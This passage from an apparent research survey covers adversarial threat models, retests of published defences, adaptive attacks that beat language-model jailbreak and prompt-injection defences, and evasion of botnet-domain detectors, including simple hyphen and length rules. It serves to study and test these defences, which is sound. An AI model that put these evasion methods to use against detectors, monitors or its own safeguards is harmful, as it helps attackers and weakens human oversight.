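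Suppose the ransomware's author can add up to three operations in total, in any mix of the two kinds. Of the ten possible combinations, counting the one that adds nothing, only three ordinary operations evades detection. An author with the weights can pick that combination immediately, while one who doesn't know which kind lowers the score and picks at random succeeds one time in ten. If the limit is two operations, the lowest possible score is 3, so every combination fails and knowing the weights does not help.

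The same distinction applies to altered weights. Suppose the detector stores each of its three numbers in four binary digits worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, a common way to represent negative numbers. An attacker who can flip one bit then has twelve choices. For the unchanged ransomware, they lead to these results:

| Stored number | Flip the 1 | Flip the 2 | Flip the 4 | Flip the −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
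| Weight on $a$: 2 | 3, score 8, flagged | 0, score −1, missed | 6, score 17, flagged | −6, score −19, missed |
| Weight on $b$: −1 | −2, score 4, flagged | −3, score 3, flagged | −5, score 1, missed | 7, score 13, flagged |
| Threshold: 3 | 2, score 5, flagged | 1, score 5, flagged | 7, score 5, missed | −5, score 5, flagged |

Four of the twelve bit flips let the ransomware through. An attacker who knows the weights can choose one of those four, and one who flips a bit at random has a one-in-three chance of success. Even the random attacker does better than a fully informed author who can only add one ordinary operation, since that author never succeeds. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can flip bits and knows the architecture but not the weights.

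We can only partly rank the kinds of information an attacker might have. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, rank one source of information above another if an efficient program could compute the second from the first. Weights rank above access to the model's scores, because anyone with the weights can run the model. Scores rank above verdicts, because the highest score gives the verdict. Some sources can't be ranked against each other, such as the architecture and access to the scores, because neither can be efficiently computed from the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw separate diagrams for information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence.

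Seeing a classifier's scores is usually less informative than seeing its weights, because infinitely many settings of a neural network's weights may agree with any finite list of scores. A purely linear model is an exception, as with the spam filter whose weights could be recovered from the totals it reported.

A higher rank doesn't guarantee a much higher success rate. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published attacks on undefended classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. White-box attacks made the classifiers misclassify more than 95 per cent of images. One transfer attack, which used the training data and training procedure but not the weights, reached 93 per cent, and one that used only the classifiers' verdicts reached 99 per cent. The attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image, so their success rates are only roughly comparable. Even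 so, it seems an attacker can often make up for missing weights with training data or repeated queries.

The order of moves also matters. In all three formulas, the attacker chooses $x'$ after the model is fixed. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a great advantage if the attacker must move first, because any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. A white-box attacker who moves last can adapt to the trained model.

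### What a robustness result covers

As the previous section showed, a fully informed attacker can use every attack available to a less informed attacker with the same powers. $R_{\text{input}}$ therefore limits the success of every attacker who must pick from $A(x)$, even one who guesses the best input by luck. If the ransomware's author can add only one operation to $(3, 1)$, the lowest score anybody can reach is four.

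The guarantee needs the true maximum or an upper bound on it, not just the result of the attacks a tester tried. Carlini and colleagues note that computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable.

Defences that draw a fresh secret $r$ for each prediction need one more assumption, because the attacker may choose $x'$ before or after learning $r$. The two cases are related by

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_\theta(x', r), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f_\theta(x', r), y)\Big].$$

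On the left, the attacker must find one input that works for most values of $r$, while on the right the attacker can tailor the input to each value. A defender who claims only the loss on the left must keep $r$ secret until the attacker has submitted the input.

Extra capabilities are another matter. Since $B(\theta)$ contains the original weights and $T(D)$ contains the original data, an attacker with either power can always decline to use it. It follows that

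$$R_{\text{input}} \le R_{\text{weights}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{input}} \le R_{\text{data}}.$$

A detector that fails against changed inputs also fails against attackers who can do more, but one that withstands changed inputs may still fail against them. For example, if all ransomware has the features $(3, 1)$ and its authors can add one operation, $R_{\text{input}}$ is 0. Flipping one bit of $\theta$ or swapping one training program in $D$ raises the loss to 1, its maximum. Testing more inputs cannot reveal this weakness because the tests never change $\theta$ or $D$.

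The white-box attacker of Drichel and colleagues is therefore the strongest only among attackers who are limited to changing the input. One attacker is sure to be at least as strong as another only if the first knows at least as much and can do at least as much. A white-box attacker limited to inputs and a blind attacker who can flip bits are not comparable, and a defence may stop either without stopping the other.

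### Choosing the set of inputs

The formula for worst-case loss keeps the same label $y$ for every $x'$ in $A(x)$, so $A(x)$ must contain only inputs for which $y$ is still correct. In image research, a small limit on the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is a simple way to ensure this. A photograph of a cat in which no pixel has changed by more than a few shades is still a photograph of a cat, so nobody needs to check the label by hand.

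In security, the label usually stays correct for a different reason. A program that encrypts people's documents for ransom is still malicious however many harmless operations its author adds. Gilmer and colleagues arrange attackers' options on a scale from unnoticeable changes to unconstrained inputs. Malware falls near the unconstrained end. Even for pictures, limiting attackers to small changes may be wrong. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and must get it past software that detects copyrighted video. The pirates can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want a free fight will tolerate obvious changes.

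Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that a threat model for real objects such as programs must specify which changes the attacker can make automatically, which behaviour the object must preserve, how plausible it must look to a human inspector, and which routine processing the changes must survive. For example, if the defender strips out code that never runs, an attacker gains nothing by adding such code. Their attack on Android malware detectors only adds code, taken from harmless apps, so that the malicious code stays intact.

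A classifier works on a list of numbers, called features, that other code extracts from the object. An attacker can often easily find a list of numbers that the classifier would pass, but building a working program that has those numbers is hard. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term side-effect features for the unwanted changes that come with a real modification. Suppose the ransomware's author adds a software library that contains three ordinary operations and one suspicious one. The result is $(4, 4)$, which scores 4, so the detector flags it. Without the suspicious operation, the result would have been $(3, 4)$, which would have passed.

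They proved that an attack with a real object can exist only if an attack on the features exists within the limits that real objects impose. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change of features with some valid change to the object. A tester who finds that no permitted list of features evades the classifier has therefore ruled out attacks with real programs, as long as the permitted lists include all those that real programs can produce. But a successful attack on the features alone may exaggerate the danger.

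Exact rules define the set of allowed domain names. Drichel and colleagues require a name that could be registered. The part they consider can have at most 63 characters, all of them letters, digits or hyphens. It cannot begin or end with a hyphen, and only specially encoded international names can have hyphens in both the third and fourth positions. They also set a minimum of seven characters, because shorter names are more likely to be taken. If all 160.8 million registered .com names had six characters, they would take up about 6.6 per cent of the possible six-character names, whereas the same number of seven-character names would take up at most 0.2 per cent of the possibilities.

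The paper sets no limit on how far a new name may be from the old one, since ordinary users never see the lookups that infected computers make. It warns that training a detector only against small changes could create a false sense of security, because an attacker can repeat the same attack with larger ones. These rules still allow roughly $6 \times 10^{98}$ names, so nobody can find the maximum by trying them all.

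Unbounded changes make robustness much harder to achieve. If the ransomware's author can add as many ordinary operations as they like, they can push the score $2a - b$ below any threshold. The defender could drop $b$ and use $2a$ alone, so that adding ordinary operations never lowers the score. But a harmless backup program with $a = 2$ and $b = 6$ would then score 4 instead of −2, and the detector would block it.

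A detector of botnet domains can't escape in this way, because a botnet can use almost any spelling. Any unregistered name that the detector passes is therefore a possible attack, and the true worst-case loss is 1 unless the detector blocks every name that the attacker could register. A useful detector must pass some of these names, because people mistype addresses. A botnet needs more than one name, so the remaining question is how easily an attacker can find many that pass. Drichel and colleagues therefore require an attack to turn different old names into different new ones as far as possible.

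Carlini and colleagues defend research on small changes by arguing that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This follows if a realistic attacker could make the same small changes, which is often true for photographs but not for malware, where changing a single byte may stop the program from running. Carlini and colleagues agree that passing a test with small changes does not establish robustness to realistic attacks.

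### What an input-only threat model excludes

Restricting the attacker to changing inputs is standard in research on malware detectors. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025), for example, assumes that the training procedure and the model's parameters stay the same. However, a working detector also has parts other than the model and its input.

Some code must count the operations in each program before the detector can compute $2a - b$. If an attacker rewrites this code so that it adds 3 to every $b$, the ransomware scores 2 and gets through, although its file and the weights are unchanged. An input-only threat model excludes this attack but still allows a malformed file that makes the original code miscount, because the attacker changes only the file. Testers should therefore treat $f_\theta$ as the whole path from the submitted file to the verdict.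 A test that feeds counts directly into the formula would miss the malformed file.

Side channels are unintended leaks, such as the time or electrical power that a computation uses. A leak that reveals only the weights gives a white-box attacker nothing new. But a leak that reveals a fresh random number before the attacker submits an input lets the attacker cause the larger loss in the comparison above. Other side channels may expose what legitimate users submit, which harms those users without causing a wrong verdict.

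The restriction also rules out replacing the model file, changing the threshold in a settings menu, altering the verdict before it reaches the program that acts on it, and switching the detector off. Gilmer and colleagues advise researchers to check whether the attacker has an easier route that needs no classification error. If such a route exists, a study of adversarial examples may be missing what matters most for that system's security.

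An attacker who can only submit inputs may still be able to poison a model that trains on those inputs. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn rules from live traffic, points out that attackers can influence such a system through the traffic it learns from. If the ransomware detector retrains on the harmless programs that users send it, the ransomware's author can submit the harmless program that scores 5 and wait for the threshold to rise to 6.

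## Experiments: defences tested again by attackers who know them

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when someone attacks it. Anyone with the classifier's weights can measure this, but a better attack may lower the figure. Since at least 2017, researchers have therefore tried to reduce the accuracy of published defences further than the inventors did, while keeping to the limits that the inventors set for the attacker. Most of the retests below concern photographs, so their figures do not apply to malware detectors, although the same testing mistakes might occur there.

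Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors had claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proving it. The new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below what the inventors had claimed. The better one still classified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly.

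### How a defence hides its gradients

The seven weakened defences all masked their gradients, so the inputs that fooled them were harder to find but still existed.

In an invented example, a classifier computes the score $u - v$ from the brightness of two pixels, $u$ and $v$. It labels a picture "cat" if the score is more than 5 and "dog" otherwise. A picture with $u = 58$ and $v = 43$ scores 15, so its label is "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8. The gradient of the score is $(1, -1)$, so the attacker lowers $u$ to 50 and raises $v$ to 51. The score drops to −1 and the label becomes "dog".

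Now the defender rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of ten before classifying the picture. The original picture becomes $(60, 40)$ and scores 20. Moving $u$ from 58 to 57.9 doesn't change the score, because $u$ still rounds to 60. The gradient is zero, so an attack that follows it never moves. But the picture $(50, 51)$ still gets the answer "dog", because it rounds to $(50, 50)$ and scores 0. A tester who tries only the gradient attack will miss this picture and report that the defence works.

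An attacker who knows about the rounding can recover the missing direction. Rounding leaves a number close to its old value, so the attacker runs the classifier with the rounding in place but computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the rest of the classifier, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This gives $(1, -1)$ again and leads to $(50, 51)$. Athalye and colleagues extended the method to other steps that block gradients, replacing each step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient.

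Even an attacker who doesn't know about the rounding could make progress by taking bigger steps. Lowering $u$ by 8 cuts the score from 20 to 10, so the attacker learns which way to change $u$. An attack that uses only the classifier's scores can therefore beat a careless attack that uses its weights.

Randomness can mask gradients too. If the defence alters each input at random before classifying it, the gradient from one run may be of little use in the next. The attacker can average over many runs, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average:

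$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f(x, r)\big] = \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(x, r)\big].$$

One of the nine defences resized each image by a random amount and added a blank border of random width. Its inventors reported 32.8 per cent accuracy against an attack that used a small, fixed set of these changes, and they considered an attack on the full range computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range and reduced accuracy to 0 per cent.

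A long chain of calculations can also make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. PixelDefend, another of the nine, used a second neural network to clean up each image, pixel by pixel, before classification. Its inventors reported 46 per cent accuracy and thought that attacking the whole chain would be too difficult and require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the cleaning step and reduced accuracy to 9 per cent.

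### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all inventors of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were adequate. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only techniques that other researchers had already published. They reported results for every defence they chose, but because they chose them to illustrate different ideas, the result is not a failure rate for all defences. The inventors of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

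One of these defences deliberately masked its gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could alter which values were kept, so the output shifted abruptly and the gradient at any one point was almost useless. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent. They concluded that adding the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

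Another of the thirteen defences failed for a different reason. It added noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores changed too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise. Its inventors reported that it detected 71.4 per cent of attacks. Standard attacks produce images with unusual scores, but an attacker can instead search for altered images whose scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, detection fell to 17 per cent, and to 0 once they also averaged over the noise.

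These figures do not directly measure the value of secrecy. The inventors knew everything about their own defences when they tested them, so the first tests and the retests differed mainly in how well the testers used what they knew. To measure the effect of knowledge, an experimenter has to keep the defence fixed and give attackers different amounts of information about it.

### SHIELD at four levels of knowledge

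In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) retested the SHIELD defence against attackers who knew about it. SHIELD compresses random patches of an image by different amounts, then takes a majority vote among four neural networks trained on compressed images. Its inventors expected compression to remove small adversarial changes and deprive attackers of useful gradients. They had originally tested it against an attacker who knew the networks' architecture but did not have the weights or know about the defence. Five of SHIELD's eight inventors took part in the retest.

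The team attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel by at most 16 shades out of 255. For each picture, they targeted the class to which the attacked model assigned the lowest probability. Their main method was projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the limit.

| What the attacker knows | SHIELD's accuracy | Attacker gets the chosen class |
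|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| Architecture, the defence and its settings | 21.4% | 0% |
| All of these and the weights | 1.7% | 64.3% |

SHIELD's accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points when the attacker knew the defence, and by about 20 more when the attacker also knew the weights. The attacker who knew the defence but not the weights trained four substitute networks and attacked those. When this attacker used only one substitute, SHIELD's accuracy was 30.3 per cent. An attacker who had the weights of only one of the four real networks reduced it to 20.3 per cent.

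The two columns would lead a defender to different conclusions. Without the weights, the attacker never got the classifier to output the chosen class, which might reassure someone worried about impersonation in a face-recognition system. But a malware detector usually has only two classes, so any wrong answer about a malicious file is what the attacker wants. The accuracy column is the better guide for such a detector, and it shows serious damage even without the weights.

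Cornelius and colleagues thought an attacker might realistically lack the model's weights, since an owner may keep the model on a server. They did not expect the defence itself to stay secret, because few defences are known and an attacker can try them all. They also found that training SHIELD's four networks separately, instead of starting them all from the same pretrained network, cut the white-box attacker's success at forcing a chosen class from 64.3 to 48.9 per cent. Accuracy under attack was still only 2.2 per cent.

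An accident in testing, as well as secrecy, had made SHIELD look more robust than it was. Cornelius noticed that the original test code cropped the edges of each image before classifying it, a step the attacks were not designed to account for. The cropping contributed significantly to the published robustness. The figures in the table come from tests without it.

### When a black-box attack does better

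In his talk *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, IBM researcher Kevin Eykholt questions the practice of testing against white-box attackers. He argues that many published defences pass white-box tests but fail against black-box attackers, because they make adversarial examples harder to find without making the model better at classifying them. He concludes that evaluators should concentrate on black-box attacks.

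One of the nine defences from 2018 fits his description. It replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, which blocked the gradient. With adversarial training added, its inventors reported 80 per cent accuracy under white-box attack. Images designed to fool a different model reduced this to 67 per cent, so this black-box attack was more effective than the white-box one. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy dropped to 30 per cent, lower than with adversarial training alone.

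The 80 per cent figure came from the inventors' attack, and someone with the weights could have mounted a much stronger one. A white-box attacker can also use any black-box method, so when a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that the white-box attack needs repair. They advise testers to find the inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeded and work out why the white-box attack failed on them. Eykholt's observation is therefore a good reason to run black-box attacks, but not to drop white-box ones.

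A test labelled white-box can also be weak. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) evaluated a defence that combines dozens of classifiers, each applied to a different transformation of the image. They tested it against attackers with four levels of knowledge, which is good practice. But for the white-box attacker, they used the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which Carlini and colleagues warn against using alone because many defences stop it but fail against stronger attacks.

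Evaluators now have several ways to catch a weak attack:

- They check that many small steps do more damage than one large step, and that a looser limit on changes never makes the attack less successful.
- They try random changes, attacks that use only scores or verdicts, and attacks transferred from a similar model.
- They double the number of steps to see whether the attack had stopped too early.
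- They remove the limit on changes altogether. Accuracy should then fall to 0, since the attacker can replace the input with something else entirely.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied the last check to classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. One standard attack left them with 16 per cent accuracy even when it was allowed unlimited changes, which meant that the attack was failing.

Testers should also combine attacks input by input. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on files 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on files 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who picks the better one for each file fools the classifier on seven, so the tester should report 30 per cent.

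Many researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts how the reported robustness of many models fell when AutoAttack was introduced. But AutoAttack does not adapt to new defences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested a defence that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the defence was still 61.8 per cent accurate under AutoAttack. The team then replaced the defence's unusual voting rule with a plain average, attacked that version, and used the resulting images against the real one. When they also averaged over the noise and did some further tuning, accuracy fell to about 11 per cent.

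The retesters also checked the attack used in the original evaluation. They retrained the last layer of the model so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then measured how often the attack found one. It succeeded only 60 per cent of the time. The first version of the retest had a bug of its own, found by one of the defence's inventors, that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. The corrected figures still refute the claim, but a separate program should check the finished adversarial examples against the limit to catch such bugs.

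In a later paper, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object that white-box tests isolate the classifier from the monitoring, logging and access controls that protect it in use. They still found that white-box attacks expose more failures. On a model with adversarial training, accuracy was 51.6 per cent under a white-box attack and 81.3 per cent under a black-box one. But attacks usually need several attempts, and successive attempts look alike. In a simulation, a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 caught 93 of 100 white-box attackers and 87 of 100 black-box attackers.

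This is a strong argument for monitoring, especially against people who must query a server to learn anything. It is much weaker against someone who has a copy of the weights. The simulated white-box attackers sent all their attempts through the monitored system, but real ones could run them on their own computer and submit only the finished input. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary if the attacker has already prepared an adversarial example.

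### Retests of language-model defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. The best AI agent at the time broke 21 per cent of the real defences in the paper's collection.

Much of this history has recurred with defences for language models. These defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, or prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for a user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve such defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which often used a fixed list of old attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded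 more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

Four of the twelve defences were classifiers that screen text for attacks. Three let through more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. The attackers could see each classifier's verdict and confidence score but did not need its weights. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, regardless of the computing power required, so they gave their attackers plenty of it. They still considered the classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

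Another of the twelve defences relied partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden instruction. An attack designed without any knowledge of the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one designed with full knowledge succeeded 95 per cent. Secrecy therefore helped, but much less than it had helped SHIELD.

Results from 2026 are similar, with some exceptions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with the best results on fixed tests let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before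 the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

Adaptive attacks can still have a low success rate. In one comparison in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a stock attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios and an adaptive one in 6, with only 25 queries allowed. Attacks in the same study worked better when the attacker could see the defending model's reasoning, so here too some of the measured robustness depended on the attacker not seeing it.

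### What the attackers were given

The experiments on SHIELD and on the defence with the hidden instruction show that the original robustness figures were too high because the attackers knew too little about the defences. The experimenters supplied the missing knowledge themselves, so the results cannot show that a real attacker would ever have it.

Eykholt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2023 on a classifier that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The imagined attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open one patient's file and makes other requests to cover it up. If the attacker knew the classifier and the hospital's entire access log, the classifier missed the forbidden request 77 per cent of the time and the covering requests every time. If the attacker knew only part of the log, these rates fell to 70 and 25 per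 cent.

Even the partial log gave the attacker far more requests than a doctor would know of. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30 per cent of an average week's log would contain about 24,700 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. They also ask how a doctor would get hold of the classifier, which the hospital's IT staff would normally run. Someone on that staff might have both the classifier and the log, but could probably bypass the classifier altogether.

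## Experiment: white-box attacks on a detector of botnet domains

The person who controls a botnet needs a way to send it orders. If every infected computer carries the address of the same server, defenders who take the malware apart can find the address and block it. Many malware writers therefore build in a domain generation algorithm, a program that turns a shared starting value, such as today's date, into a long list of domain names. The Conficker worm first used this technique in 2008, according to *A systematic literature review of adversarial domain generation and defense* (Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, 2026).

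The infected computers look up these names one by one until they get a response. The controller runs the same algorithm, and so knows the list in advance and can register a few of the names. If the list has 1,000 names a day, defenders have to block all of them, because the controller needs only one to get through.

Most of the names on the list don't exist, so an infected computer makes many failed lookups. A classifier can check the failed lookups on a network and flag names that look generated. Uninfected computers make failed lookups too, for instance when someone mistypes an address. Failed lookups are far fewer than successful ones and expose less about people's browsing. They also usually reveal an infection before the botnet receives orders to do harm.

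### The threat model and the detector

Drichel and colleagues argue that a detector of botnet domains "should be secure even if the attacker knows the system", and limit the attacker to "read-only access to the system". They reviewed 14 earlier papers on fooling these detectors and found that only two mentioned a threat model. Five papers demonstrated attacks without trying to defend against them. Four trained a classifier on an attack and tested it on the same attack, and the other five trained on one attack and tested on one or two others. Some of the papers limited how far a domain name could change, but Drichel and colleagues dropped this restriction.

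Twelve of the 14 papers used artificial data, typically lists of popular websites, in place of recorded traffic. This can make attacks look stronger than they are. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020) tested two published evasion methods and found that classifiers trained on a popularity list were easier to fool than classifiers trained on real failed lookups. One of the methods generates domain names by altering entries from such a list. The advantage of training on real traffic depends partly on keeping it secret, because an attacker who obtained similar recordings could imitate them.

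The detector under attack came from an earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023). Classifiers of generated names had reached accuracies above 99.8 per cent, but the study found that they relied on shortcuts. Drichel and Meyer used explainability techniques, which estimate how much each character contributes to a classification. When they put "www." in front of generated names that the classifiers had detected, the classifiers missed 74 per cent of them. An ending that never appeared in the training data, such as ".support", could have the same effect.

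Drichel and Meyer responded by training a classifier only on the part of the name that somebody has to register, such as "example" in "www.example.com", because attackers can choose the rest freely. In a test on balanced data, accuracy fell considerably, to 89 per cent, partly because the test also excluded duplicates and invalid names that had been easy to classify.

### From vectors back to names

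Gradient attacks on images rely on small changes to pixel values, but a character in a domain name can't be changed slightly. The detector is a neural network that first replaces each character with a vector of 128 numbers learned in training, and an attacker can use the gradient to adjust those numbers. The resulting vectors almost never match any character, so the attacker still has to turn them into a domain name.

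Drichel and colleagues did this by choosing the nearest permitted character for each vector. If $v$ is the altered vector, $W_c$ the vector for character $c$, $\Sigma$ the permitted characters and $D$ a measure of distance, the choice is

$$g(v) = \arg\min_{c \in \Sigma} D(W_c, v).$$

In an invented example with two numbers per character, "a" is (0, 0), "k" is (1, 0) and the hyphen is (0, 1). If the attack moves an "a" to (0.2, 0.7), the hyphen is nearest and replaces it. A smaller move, to (0.2, 0.3), leaves "a" as the nearest character, so the letter stays the same. At the start or end of a name, where hyphens are not allowed, the method picks the nearest character other than a hyphen.

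The attacker also has to choose the length of the name. The detector fills the positions after a short name with a padding symbol, and an attack may produce something close to padding in the middle of a name. One method ends the name at the first such position, with a minimum of seven characters. A stronger method tries every length from 7 to 63 and keeps the name that produces the largest detector error.

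The team combined these two methods with three measures of distance, giving six ways to turn vectors into names. They applied each of the six to five attacks, which made 30 attacks. The five were two versions of projected gradient descent, two attacks adapted from AutoAttack, and one by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that fools the detector. The other two attacks work directly on characters. HotFlip uses gradients to decide which characters to swap, and MaskDGA replaces about half the characters in a name.

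### One changed character

The harmless names came from a month of failed lookups at RWTH Aachen University in 2017. After the team reduced them to distinct registrable parts, about 125,000 remained. The team added a similar number of generated names, at most 2,350 from each of 84 algorithms. These came from DGArchive, a collection that researchers build by reverse-engineering malware.

They trained five versions of the detector on different splits of this data. For each version, they used 75 per cent of the data for training and 5 per cent to decide when to stop. They built the attacks on that version from generated names in the remaining 20 per cent, which it had not seen.

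Nineteen of the 32 attacks had false-negative rates near 100 per cent. HotFlip reached 94.04 per cent by changing one character and 99.48 per cent by changing two. The weakest attacks combined Carlini and Wagner's method with the simpler choice of length, and the detector missed 10 to 15 per cent of the domain names they produced. That method looks for small changes, and converting the vectors back to characters erased most of them.

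For a botnet, the share of usable names matters more than the detector's false-negative rate. One AutoAttack variant fooled the detector 99.7 per cent of the time, but it produced so many duplicates that only 45 per cent of its output was usable.

The team also tested the detector on published names that other researchers had designed to fool different models. It missed between 34 and 80 per cent of these, depending on the method. MaskDGA was tested both with and without access to the detector, so its results give a rough measure of how much the weights help an attacker. The detector missed 99.5 per cent of the names MaskDGA generated with access to it, and 78 per cent of MaskDGA's published names, which were computed on another model. An attacker without the weights would have done worse, but still well enough to run a botnet.

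### Training on the attacks

Drichel and colleagues then adversarially trained some detectors on altered vectors, some on the finished names, and some on both in random alternation. An attacker who could submit arbitrary vectors would be stronger than one who must submit names, but training against the stronger attacker may be partly wasted on vectors that no name can produce. Training on both worked best on average across the attacks that produce names.

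The improvement was uneven. In the first of the five versions, joint training cut the false-negative rate under one projected gradient attack from 100 to 59 per cent, and under one Carlini and Wagner attack from 98 to 25 per cent. The rate was still 96 per cent under HotFlip and 94 or 95 per cent under three other attacks. An operator who required security against a white-box attacker would have almost as much reason to reject the hardened detector as the original.

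To simulate attacks not yet invented, the team trained the detector with one attack, or one method of generating domain names, left out at a time, then tested it on what they had omitted. They judged that it still caught most of the omitted attacks well enough. MaskDGA's rate rose from 77 to 92 per cent when they left it out, and HotFlip's from 96 to 99.

Leaving a version of projected gradient descent out of training unexpectedly made the first detector much better at resisting some other attacks, and the success rate of one fell from 80 to 29 per cent. The same happened with the second detector but not with the other three, whose fully trained versions were already about as robust. This is probably because training sometimes settles on a poor solution. The team advises owners to attack each hardened model again before using it, because the same training method can produce detectors of quite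 different strength.

They also give a reason not to take the remaining 94 to 96 per cent too seriously. An attacker with full knowledge and no limit on changes will eventually find names that look just like harmless ones, and a good classifier should pass those. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it is less comforting for the operator, since a botnet can use a harmless-looking name as well as any other.

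### Two rules that anyone could use

The most practical result came from reading the names that the attacks produced, in which hyphens were the most common character. The university's harmless names contained a fair number of hyphens and the generated names in DGArchive almost none, so the detector had apparently learned to treat a hyphen as a sign that a name was harmless. Many of the successful names were also longer than 40 characters, although hardly any name in the training data, harmless or generated, had more than 35.

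The team turned each observation into a rule that needs no access to the detector:

- HyphenDGA replaces about half the characters in a generated name with hyphens, so that "kqzvwxplt" might become "k-z--xp-t".
- LengthDGA puts the letter "i" in front of a name until it is 48 characters long.

The original detector missed 99.9 per cent of HyphenDGA domains and 96.0 per cent of LengthDGA domains. Joint training reduced these rates to 40.0 and 2.4 per cent, although the training had used neither rule.

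Drichel and Meyer had missed the weakness involving hyphens in their 2023 study. They had noticed that classifiers tended to treat long names as harmless, but they expected an attacker to gain little from this, because a longer generated name also gives the classifier more evidence. A row of "i"s adds length without much evidence. In this case, white-box attacks found weaknesses that a careful inspection of the same kind of classifier had not.

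The rules are also much easier to use than the attacks that revealed them. Infected computers have to produce the same names as their controller. To use HotFlip, the malware would have to carry a copy of the detector and run the attack, or carry a list of names generated in advance, which defenders could extract. HyphenDGA needs only a few extra lines of code.

The table compares attacks that need the detector's weights with attacks that don't. The figures for the two rules are averages over all five versions of the detector, and the rest come from the first version.

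| Attack | Needs the weights | Missed before hardening | Missed after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Yes | nearly 100% | 96% |
| MaskDGA, run on the detector | Yes | 99% | 77% |
| MaskDGA, published names | No | 78% | 48% |
| KhaosDGA, published names | No | 79% | 80% |
| DeceptionDGA, published names | No | 74% | 74% |
| DeepDGA, published names | No | 25% | 18% |
| HyphenDGA | No | 99.9% | 40.0% |
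| LengthDGA | No | 96.0% | 2.4% |

Before hardening, an attacker who knew only the hyphen rule succeeded as often as one who had all the weights. Afterwards, the rule succeeded less than half as often as HotFlip. Anyone who looked only at the worst case would miss this improvement, because the hardened detector failed against HotFlip. The team searched the hardened detector's mistakes for new patterns and found no obvious ones, which suggests that such simple rules had become harder to find.

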